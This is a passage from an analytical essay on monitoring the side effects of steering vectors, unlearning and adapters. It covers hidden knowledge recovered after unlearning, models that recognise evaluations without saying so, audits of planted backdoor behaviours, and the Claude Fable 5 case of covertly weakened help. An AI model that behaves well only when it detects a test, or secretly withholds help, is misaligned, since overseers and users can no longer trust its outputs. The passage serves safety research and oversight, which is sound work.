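| Add the steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The vectors worked only because they were much longer than the natural change, 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Copying in the natural activation at that layer alone had almost no effect. So the steering produced its answers without recreating the model's normal state at that layer.

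Another result, from Shih and colleagues, looks much like a dormant change. They kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, while part of the steering effect stayed attached to the old ones. A developer who tested only with the original labels would not have seen the difference.

The researchers tested only two settings, which they chose because steering worked well in them. They also intervened only at the last token of the prompt, and the model may keep the task's natural state elsewhere or build it in later layers. The results are enough to show that a right answer does not guarantee a natural state, but they do not show how often reaching an answer through an unnatural state causes problems.

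### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Tests of unlearning can overstate the intended change rather than miss an unintended one. A model may score low on the knowledge it was meant to lose but still produce that knowledge in another context. Shone and Dunlap, for example, found that most unlearned models could still rank the right answers first. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which models appeared to have forgotten information on standard tests but still revealed it in response to different questions and strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

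Shone and Dunlap also found that the unlearning methods that generalise best seem to hide knowledge in the way a backdoor works. According to 凤凰网's account of the study, text about computer security acts as a trigger that scrambles the model's later computation. With other methods, the model computes the answer and then suppresses it in the last few layers. These methods raise the activity of neurons that are active on all text to between 3 and 50 times its usual level, or hundreds of times with one method.

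Small changes reversed the effect. With two of the methods, the models ranked the right answer first on 32–47% of questions. Deleting a single direction from the activations raised this to 72–84%. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers. By comparison, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get just one fact wrong took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested.

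A developer might add a steering vector to an unlearned model for an unrelated purpose, such as making its tone warmer, and the vector might happen to point against the single direction that suppresses the hacking knowledge. The knowledge could then return as a side effect. The developer would see this only by repeating the unlearning tests after steering, which few would think to do.

The researchers are unlikely to have put the knowledge back when they intervened, given the results of an October 2024 experiment. According to 凤凰网, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about other removed facts that nobody could deduce from them. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the models must still have held those facts.

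### Models that recognise a test

More varied tests work for finding dormant changes if the trigger is something like a prompt in Portuguese or a jailbreak. They may not work if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, because it may recognise the new tests too, and the developer may never see how it behaves outside them.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they used the verbalizer, which puts activations into words, to find such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A developer who searched the model's written reasoning for words like "evaluation" would have missed them.

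Anthropic responded by steering the model while testing it. If v is a direction that represents recognition of a test, subtracting αv from the activations should make the model treat the test more like ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the results of inhibiting such representations in honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, and in long conversations with an automated auditor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same approach in automated audits, and also in tests of deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. It includes an estimate of how often the model recognised a test without saying so.

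This steering is also an intervention and can have side effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of honeypots normally and 7% when the developer steers against test recognition. The model might have been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, or the vector might have disturbed its refusals. The second explanation is possible because Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers from several models by steering in random directions. To separate the two, the developer needs control vectors of the same length that have nothing to do with tests. If those raise misbehaviour to 6%, test recognition can explain only about one percentage point of the increase.

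Harabor and colleagues' attempt to switch off backdoors shows why controls matter. The direction they used came from a probe designed to catch such backdoors, and it worked no better than random directions. But random vectors alone may not be a strict enough control. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen model, a random vector had an effect of 0.18 and the correct function vector 0.54, while a function vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, had an effect of at least 0.61. A developer who had compared the correct vector only with the random one would have concluded that its meaning mattered. The controls should therefore include vectors for real but unrelated concepts, such as cooking or French grammar.

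A null result also needs checking. If misbehaviour stays at 1% under steering, the model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or the vector may have failed to suppress that recognition. A probe or verbalizer applied to a later layer could help distinguish these two cases, provided it does not just detect the subtracted vector.

### How common hidden changes are

These results don't show that hidden changes are common. Grant and colleagues chose the weights of their three-unit network to make a point, and Liu and Chen added their pathways deliberately. Someone who trusts tests can reasonably reply that hidden changes in real models are probably rare, and that most of them will never affect a user.

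Liu and Chen's own results are the best evidence for that reply. They applied their test to models with no planted pathways and counted the successful interventions in which out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. With standard methods, these were at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. With average-difference vectors, the standard method closest to ordinary steering, they were at most 0.2%. Liu and Chen also trained interventions to avoid the model's main directions, which should favour hidden routes. They still found no cases in GPT-2 or Pythia, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% of these interventions' successes on the is/are task relied on out-of-range activity. They call these cases candidates because they could not confirm the mechanism without planted pathways.

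To check how reliable the low figures were, they ran the same count on models with planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. Hidden pathways that push neurons out of range therefore seem to be rare on these simple tasks. The figures provide almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of normal-looking neurons, or about steering that affects whole paragraphs.

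The reply is weaker against more ordinary dormant changes. Goyal and Daumé's steered Llama model kept most of its refusals on plain harmful requests but lost many more under jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues found that English tests understated the damage in other languages by more than half. Both problems appeared in contexts that a typical test suite leaves out, and neither required an exotic pathway. Developers should expect such changes and can find many of them by testing more widely. It is unclear how many others would still be detectable only from activations.

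### Scoring monitors on planted side effects

Researchers could test this by planting known side effects in some models, mixing in models that had a similar intervention without the side effect, and giving each kind of monitor the same computing budget to identify the models with side effects. Pope and colleagues planted personas to score their audit of outputs, and Liu and Chen planted pathways to score detectors that read activations, but neither study compared the two approaches on the same models.

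Shone and Dunlap came closer with a blind audit of 68 adapters. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word the model would hint at but never say, and ten were clean. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, with three sets of tools. 凤凰网 reports how often it identified the behaviour in 174 attempts with each set:

| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
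| Outputs, and steering along the direction that training had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and readings from individual neurons | 75% |

One adapter made a model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. With the neuron readings, the auditor still identified the behaviour in all three attempts.

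This supports the researchers who want to look inside the model, but less strongly than the rise from 40% to 75% suggests, because more than half of the gain came with steering, which the auditor used to provoke revealing outputs. Access to the model's internals helped largely by producing better tests. The audit also covered behaviours that people had deliberately trained into the model. An accidental side effect of a steering vector might leave a fainter or more obvious trace, and nobody has measured which.

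A full version of the experiment would need to test steering vectors and weight edits as well as adapters, and its monitors would need to include forecasts, run-time probes and the model's own reports. The planted side effects should range from ones that appear in every reply to ones that appear in one in ten thousand, and some should keep every neuron's activation within its natural range. Since planted side effects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, the set should also include accidental side effects that researchers have already confirmed, such as the drift towards Albania after ten edited facts.

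It would also need many more clean models. The percentages in the adapter audit cover only the 58 altered models, so they do not measure false alarms. Even if a monitor cleared all ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

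## Whether live traffic can reveal a rare side effect, and to whom

Real users supply far more cases than any set of planted models, and they send prompts that no tester would think of. Someone who watches enough of this traffic should eventually see even a rare side effect. The amount needed depends on how often the intervention runs and whether the observer knows when it has run. Both factors mattered in Claude Fable 5, the one well-documented public case.

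### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same weights as its restricted model Mythos 5 but more safeguards. If a request concerned cybersecurity or biology, classifiers could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models, but Anthropic weakened its help without telling the user. It did this by methods such as rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors or fine-tuning a small set of extra weights. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the weakening would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

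Anthropic also expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the weaker help with frontier models, according to the original system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Little of the evidence behind this prediction is public. In its launch post, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the two are the same underlying model. That is reasonable for the requests Anthropic left alone, but not for replies written under a steering vector, which changes the model's activations without changing its weights. The original system card also had a footnote about the alignment of models with this safeguard, but Anthropic removed the footnote on 11 June as no longer relevant. The changelog gives the footnote's subject but not its findings.

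Anthropic's revised card still includes one account of testing the altered model. Early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model showed apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress with external markers and internal probes, and found no increase in the version it launched. Monitoring before release therefore caught a side effect, but the account gives no sample sizes, and a check for distress would not show whether the altered model also invented more facts or wrote less secure code.

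### Why Anthropic hid it, and why critics objected

Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. thezvi explains that a visible switch to another model shows everyone which prompts trigger the classifier. If one rewording in ten gets past it, someone who can see whether each attempt worked has a 90% chance of getting through within 22 attempts. With an invisible safeguard, they would have to judge that from the quality of each answer.

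The critics' basic complaint was that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his field. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade these requests openly, as it did for biology. Others accused the company of protecting its market position, a charge that would apply even if the steering had no side effects.

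Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises the objection most relevant to monitoring. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, says the model should help as well as it can or make clear that it isn't doing so. The safeguard plausibly pushed Claude to give weaker help without saying so, regardless of its training. A company could use the same method to make a model less honest on one sensitive question, or to change its answers for one political party or one person, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

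Hidden steering also makes unaffected users suspicious. thezvi imagines users worrying about 3% of their queries when the safeguard affects only 0.03%. At most one in a hundred of those suspicions would be correct, and users could not tell which. Many people on social media were confident that the true rate was higher than 0.03%, and nobody outside the company could check.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. Its apps now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and its API returns a reason for the refusal unless the developer has opted into automatic fallback. The uproar came from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, not from anyone's analysis of Fable 5's replies, so the case is no evidence that outsiders can detect such an intervention.

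### How many requests it takes

Suppose Anthropic had wanted to confirm its prediction from live traffic, by ruling out any side effect that appears in more than 1 in 10,000 altered replies. If a side effect has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

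For p = 1/10,000, that is about 30,000 replies without a single case. Only altered replies count, and the safeguard altered about 0.03% of traffic, so the total is

30,000 / 0.0003 = 100 million requests

A service that handles 10 million requests a day would need ten days. One that handles 100,000 would need almost three years, and a single customer who sends 1,000 a day on an average mix of subjects would need about 274 years.

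How long a company keeps its records also matters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, customers must accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. If a service deleted everything after 30 days, it would need more than 3 million requests a day to have 30,000 altered replies on file at once. It could keep running totals for longer, but it couldn't grade deleted replies for a side effect it thought of later.

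The figure of 100 million is also optimistic, because it depends on the monitor recognising every case and on the replies being independent. A monitor that misses half the cases needs twice as many requests. The replies would not be independent if a few organisations sent most of the flagged requests, because their engineers would ask many similar questions about the same projects. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, 0.03% of requests concentrated in 0.1% of organisations would be roughly 30% of those organisations' traffic.

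Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies from each organisation and ρ is the correlation between replies from the same organisation. Suppose that, of the 30,000 replies, 100 came from each of 300 organisations, with a correlation of 0.1. They would carry as much information as about 2,750 independent replies, enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 900 but not 1 in 10,000.

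The calculation also applies only to failures that never happen without the intervention. Suppose the unaltered model already gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and steering raises this to 1.01%. The increase is again 1 in 10,000, but now the developer has to distinguish two nearly equal rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about 16 million altered replies and as many unaltered ones. Collecting the altered replies alone would take more than 50 billion requests.

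### How false alarms swamp the true ones

Even with enough traffic, a monitor has to pick out the affected replies. Take one that catches 95% of side effects and wrongly flags 1% of normal replies. In 100 million requests, the safeguard alters 30,000 replies, and a side effect with a rate of 1 in 10,000 appears in three of them. What the monitor's alarms are worth depends almost entirely on which replies it checks:

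| Replies checked | Number checked | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100 million | About 3 | About 1 million |
| Only the altered replies | 30,000 | About 3 | About 300 |
| Altered replies, with a second check on each alarm | 30,000, then about 300 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |

The last row assumes that the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 0.5% of the false ones, and that the two checks' errors are independent. If both checks tend to flag the same odd but harmless replies, more false alarms will remain.

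A team could read 300 replies in a few days, but not a million. The operator can get from the first row to the second with only a record of when the safeguard ran. Users don't have that record if the safeguard is invisible, so a user with an equally accurate monitor would stay in the first row.

To catch cybersecurity misuse, Anthropic already runs a probe on Fable 5's activations across all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps determine whether to block them. An operator could use the same two-stage arrangement to look for side effects. Monitoring can detect rare events too. For example, thezvi reports that deliberate misbehaviour by Mythos 5 appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored traffic.

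### What an operator can do

The operator first needs to log each firing, along with the classifier's score and the steering vector's version and strength. Without the version and strength, the operator can't tell whether a change in the failure rate came from a new vector, a higher strength of the old one or a change in what users ask.

The operator can then run the reference model on only the logged requests, which make up 0.03% of traffic. A random 1% sample of all requests would take more computing and include just 300 of the 30,000 altered replies. A small sample of unflagged requests is still worth checking, in case the vector is running when it should be off.

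Comparing two replies to the same request also helps with failures that the reference model sometimes makes too. Suppose that, in 30,000 pairs, both models fail on 280 requests, only the steered model fails on 45 and only the reference model fails on 20. The totals are 325 and 300, a difference small enough to be chance if the two groups had come from different requests. With pairs, the operator can ignore the 280 shared failures and compute

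z = (45 − 20) / √(45 + 20) ≈ 3.1

If steering made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about two times in a thousand. The advantage depends on the two models failing on mostly the same requests, so it is smaller for failures that occur at random.

In a staged release, the operator applies the intervention to a small share of flagged requests and increases the share only if nothing goes wrong. The remaining flagged requests can go to another model. For a service with 10 million requests a day, of which it flags 3,000, four one-week stages might look like this:

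| Week | Share of flagged requests steered | Altered replies so far | Rate ruled out if none shows the side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 210 | 1 in 70 |
| 2 | 10% | 2,310 | 1 in 770 |
| 3 | 50% | 12,810 | About 1 in 4,300 |
| 4 | 100% | 33,810 | About 1 in 11,000 |

The first week of monitoring protects customers from an intervention that breaks one in twenty replies, but it gives almost no evidence about rare failures. The operator can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only after the intervention has run on all flagged requests for most of a week.

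An operator could run the altered model in the background while customers receive answers from another model, and collect 30,000 of the altered model's replies before any customer saw one. This works for single questions but less well for a long coding task, because the user's later messages respond to the other model's answers.

An operator who checks the figures every day also needs a test designed for repeated checks. With an ordinary 5% test, ten evenly spaced looks at the data raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoid this problem. Suppose the operator can accept a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 1,000. The test keeps a running ratio R of how well the two rates explain the data so far. R starts at 1, and then:

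- each failure multiplies R by 0.001/0.0001 = 10;
- each clean reply multiplies R by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991.

The operator stops the intervention if R reaches 20. If the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks it. One failure is never enough to reach 20, but two are enough if they occur within the first 1,800 or so altered replies, and three are enough within about 4,300.

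Software can apply such a rule automatically. Turning off a steering vector takes one settings change, whereas undoing an unlearning procedure means replacing the weights. But if the intervention was a safeguard, turning it off gives users the help it was meant to withhold. A safer automatic rollback would send the flagged requests to another model until someone had found the cause. Automatic rollback also responds only to failures that the monitor measures, so a change that no live request has triggered yet would not set it off.

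### What outsiders can do with an API

Outsiders have a well-developed method for a related problem, checking whether a company is serving the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to an API and to their own copy of the model, and tested whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. They compared replies character by character to see whether those from the same source resembled each other more than those from different sources. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 commercial Llama endpoints they tested differed from the weights Meta had published.

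Later researchers considered providers that try to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied providers that substitute another model on only some requests, and found that tests based on text alone are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed their *Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to use ordinary-looking queries, so that a provider can't recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a small change to the model can change which is more likely.

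These tests work best when a change affects every reply. An intervention like Fable 5's affects only certain prompts, and a tester who doesn't know which ones will probably miss them all. Suppose the tester sends 25 ordinary prompts ten times each. If the intervention fires on 0.03% of prompts, the chance that any of the 25 triggers it is less than 1%. Repeating each prompt doesn't raise that chance, because the trigger depends on the prompt.

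With 1,000 different prompts, the chance that at least one triggers the safeguard is

1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

In the other 74% of cases, every reply comes from the unaltered model, so there is nothing to detect. No test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the safeguard more than 31% of the time. Even reaching that limit would require identifying a single altered reply among a thousand.

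A tester who suspects a particular subject can do much better by sending only prompts about it. If steering lowered the share of working programs from 80% to 60%, about 80 tasks on the suspected subject and 80 comparable tasks on another would usually be enough to show a difference. But the suspected tasks might be harder. To check, the tester would need the same model without the safeguard, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. This approach also detects the safeguard's intended effect, which is weaker help. The tester would still need 30,000 prompts that triggered the safeguard to rule out a side effect at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

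Outside testers can also miss an intervention without realising it. Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated business, tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on. According to thezvi, it reported that its tests never triggered the filters and concluded that its findings applied entirely to the underlying model. A tester can draw that conclusion from the replies alone only if every filter shows a visible notice when it acts.

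Because outsiders can learn so little from statistics, Forethought proposes relying on promises first and verification later. Companies would pledge not to use undisclosed conditional interventions, and would publish a "system spec" that covers the whole deployed system as well as the trained model. Employees could then report breaches, as they could if a company broke its rules for the model's behaviour. Forethought concedes that this protection is rather weak, and expects third-party verification to replace it. Verification would be easier with access to the log of firings, because the auditor would need to examine 30,000 replies, while an auditor with only the API would have to find them among 100 million requests.

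### Falling back to another model in plain view

When Fable 5 hands a request to Opus 4.8, the answer comes from a model that Anthropic has already tested and released. In the revised system card, Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, and refers readers to Opus 4.8's card for that part of the risk. Anthropic therefore no longer has to show that a steered version of Mythos 5 is safe, and no longer needs 30,000 clean altered replies.

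The handover between models still needs some testing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9% of trials. If Opus had done as well on those trials as it did overall, and Fable had matched Mythos on the rest, Fable would have scored about 86.9% instead of 84.3%. Chance or harder tasks in the fallback trials could explain the gap. But Opus also had to finish work another model had begun, which its own tests would not normally cover. Handovers can come late as well. In a test of exploiting browser flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average.

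The main drawback of visible fallback is false positives. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that its classifiers were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught benign requests. It warned that making the frontier-development safeguard visible would cause more false positives, since the classifier now had to withstand probing. It also acknowledged that a classifier introduced when it redeployed Fable 5 flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to the launch post, quoted in Interconnects, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. That figure covers cybersecurity, biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), so it can't be compared directly with the 0.03% for the hidden safeguard.

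thezvi argues that a visible safeguard would disrupt users less even if it fired ten times as often. In 100 million requests, that would mean 300,000 fallbacks instead of 30,000 hidden changes. If the requests were like Terminal-Bench tasks, on which Opus scores about 5 points lower than Mythos, roughly 16,000 of them would fail that Fable could have completed. A side effect at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would spoil three replies. Judged by the number of spoiled replies alone, visible fallback is an expensive way to avoid a rare side effect.

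The comparison changes if the operator is unsure of the numbers. The figure of three spoiled replies is an assumption that would take 100 million requests to confirm, and a common or severe side effect could make the hidden safeguard far worse. Hidden steering also leaves false positives uncorrected. If the classifier wrongly fired on 0.01% of all requests, these errors would make up a third of the hidden changes, and the people affected would not know to report them. With visible fallback, each of them sees a notice and can report the mistake. Anthropic asked users to report such mistakes and said it would use the reports to tune the classifiers.

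Fallback suits interventions that run rarely, which are also the ones that take longest to check with live traffic. It isn't an option for a vector that makes a shop's assistant friendlier, because the vector runs on every reply and there is no flagged minority to send elsewhere. But the shop can check this vector sooner, since its first 30,000 requests produce 30,000 altered replies and any customer who tests the assistant is testing the steered model.
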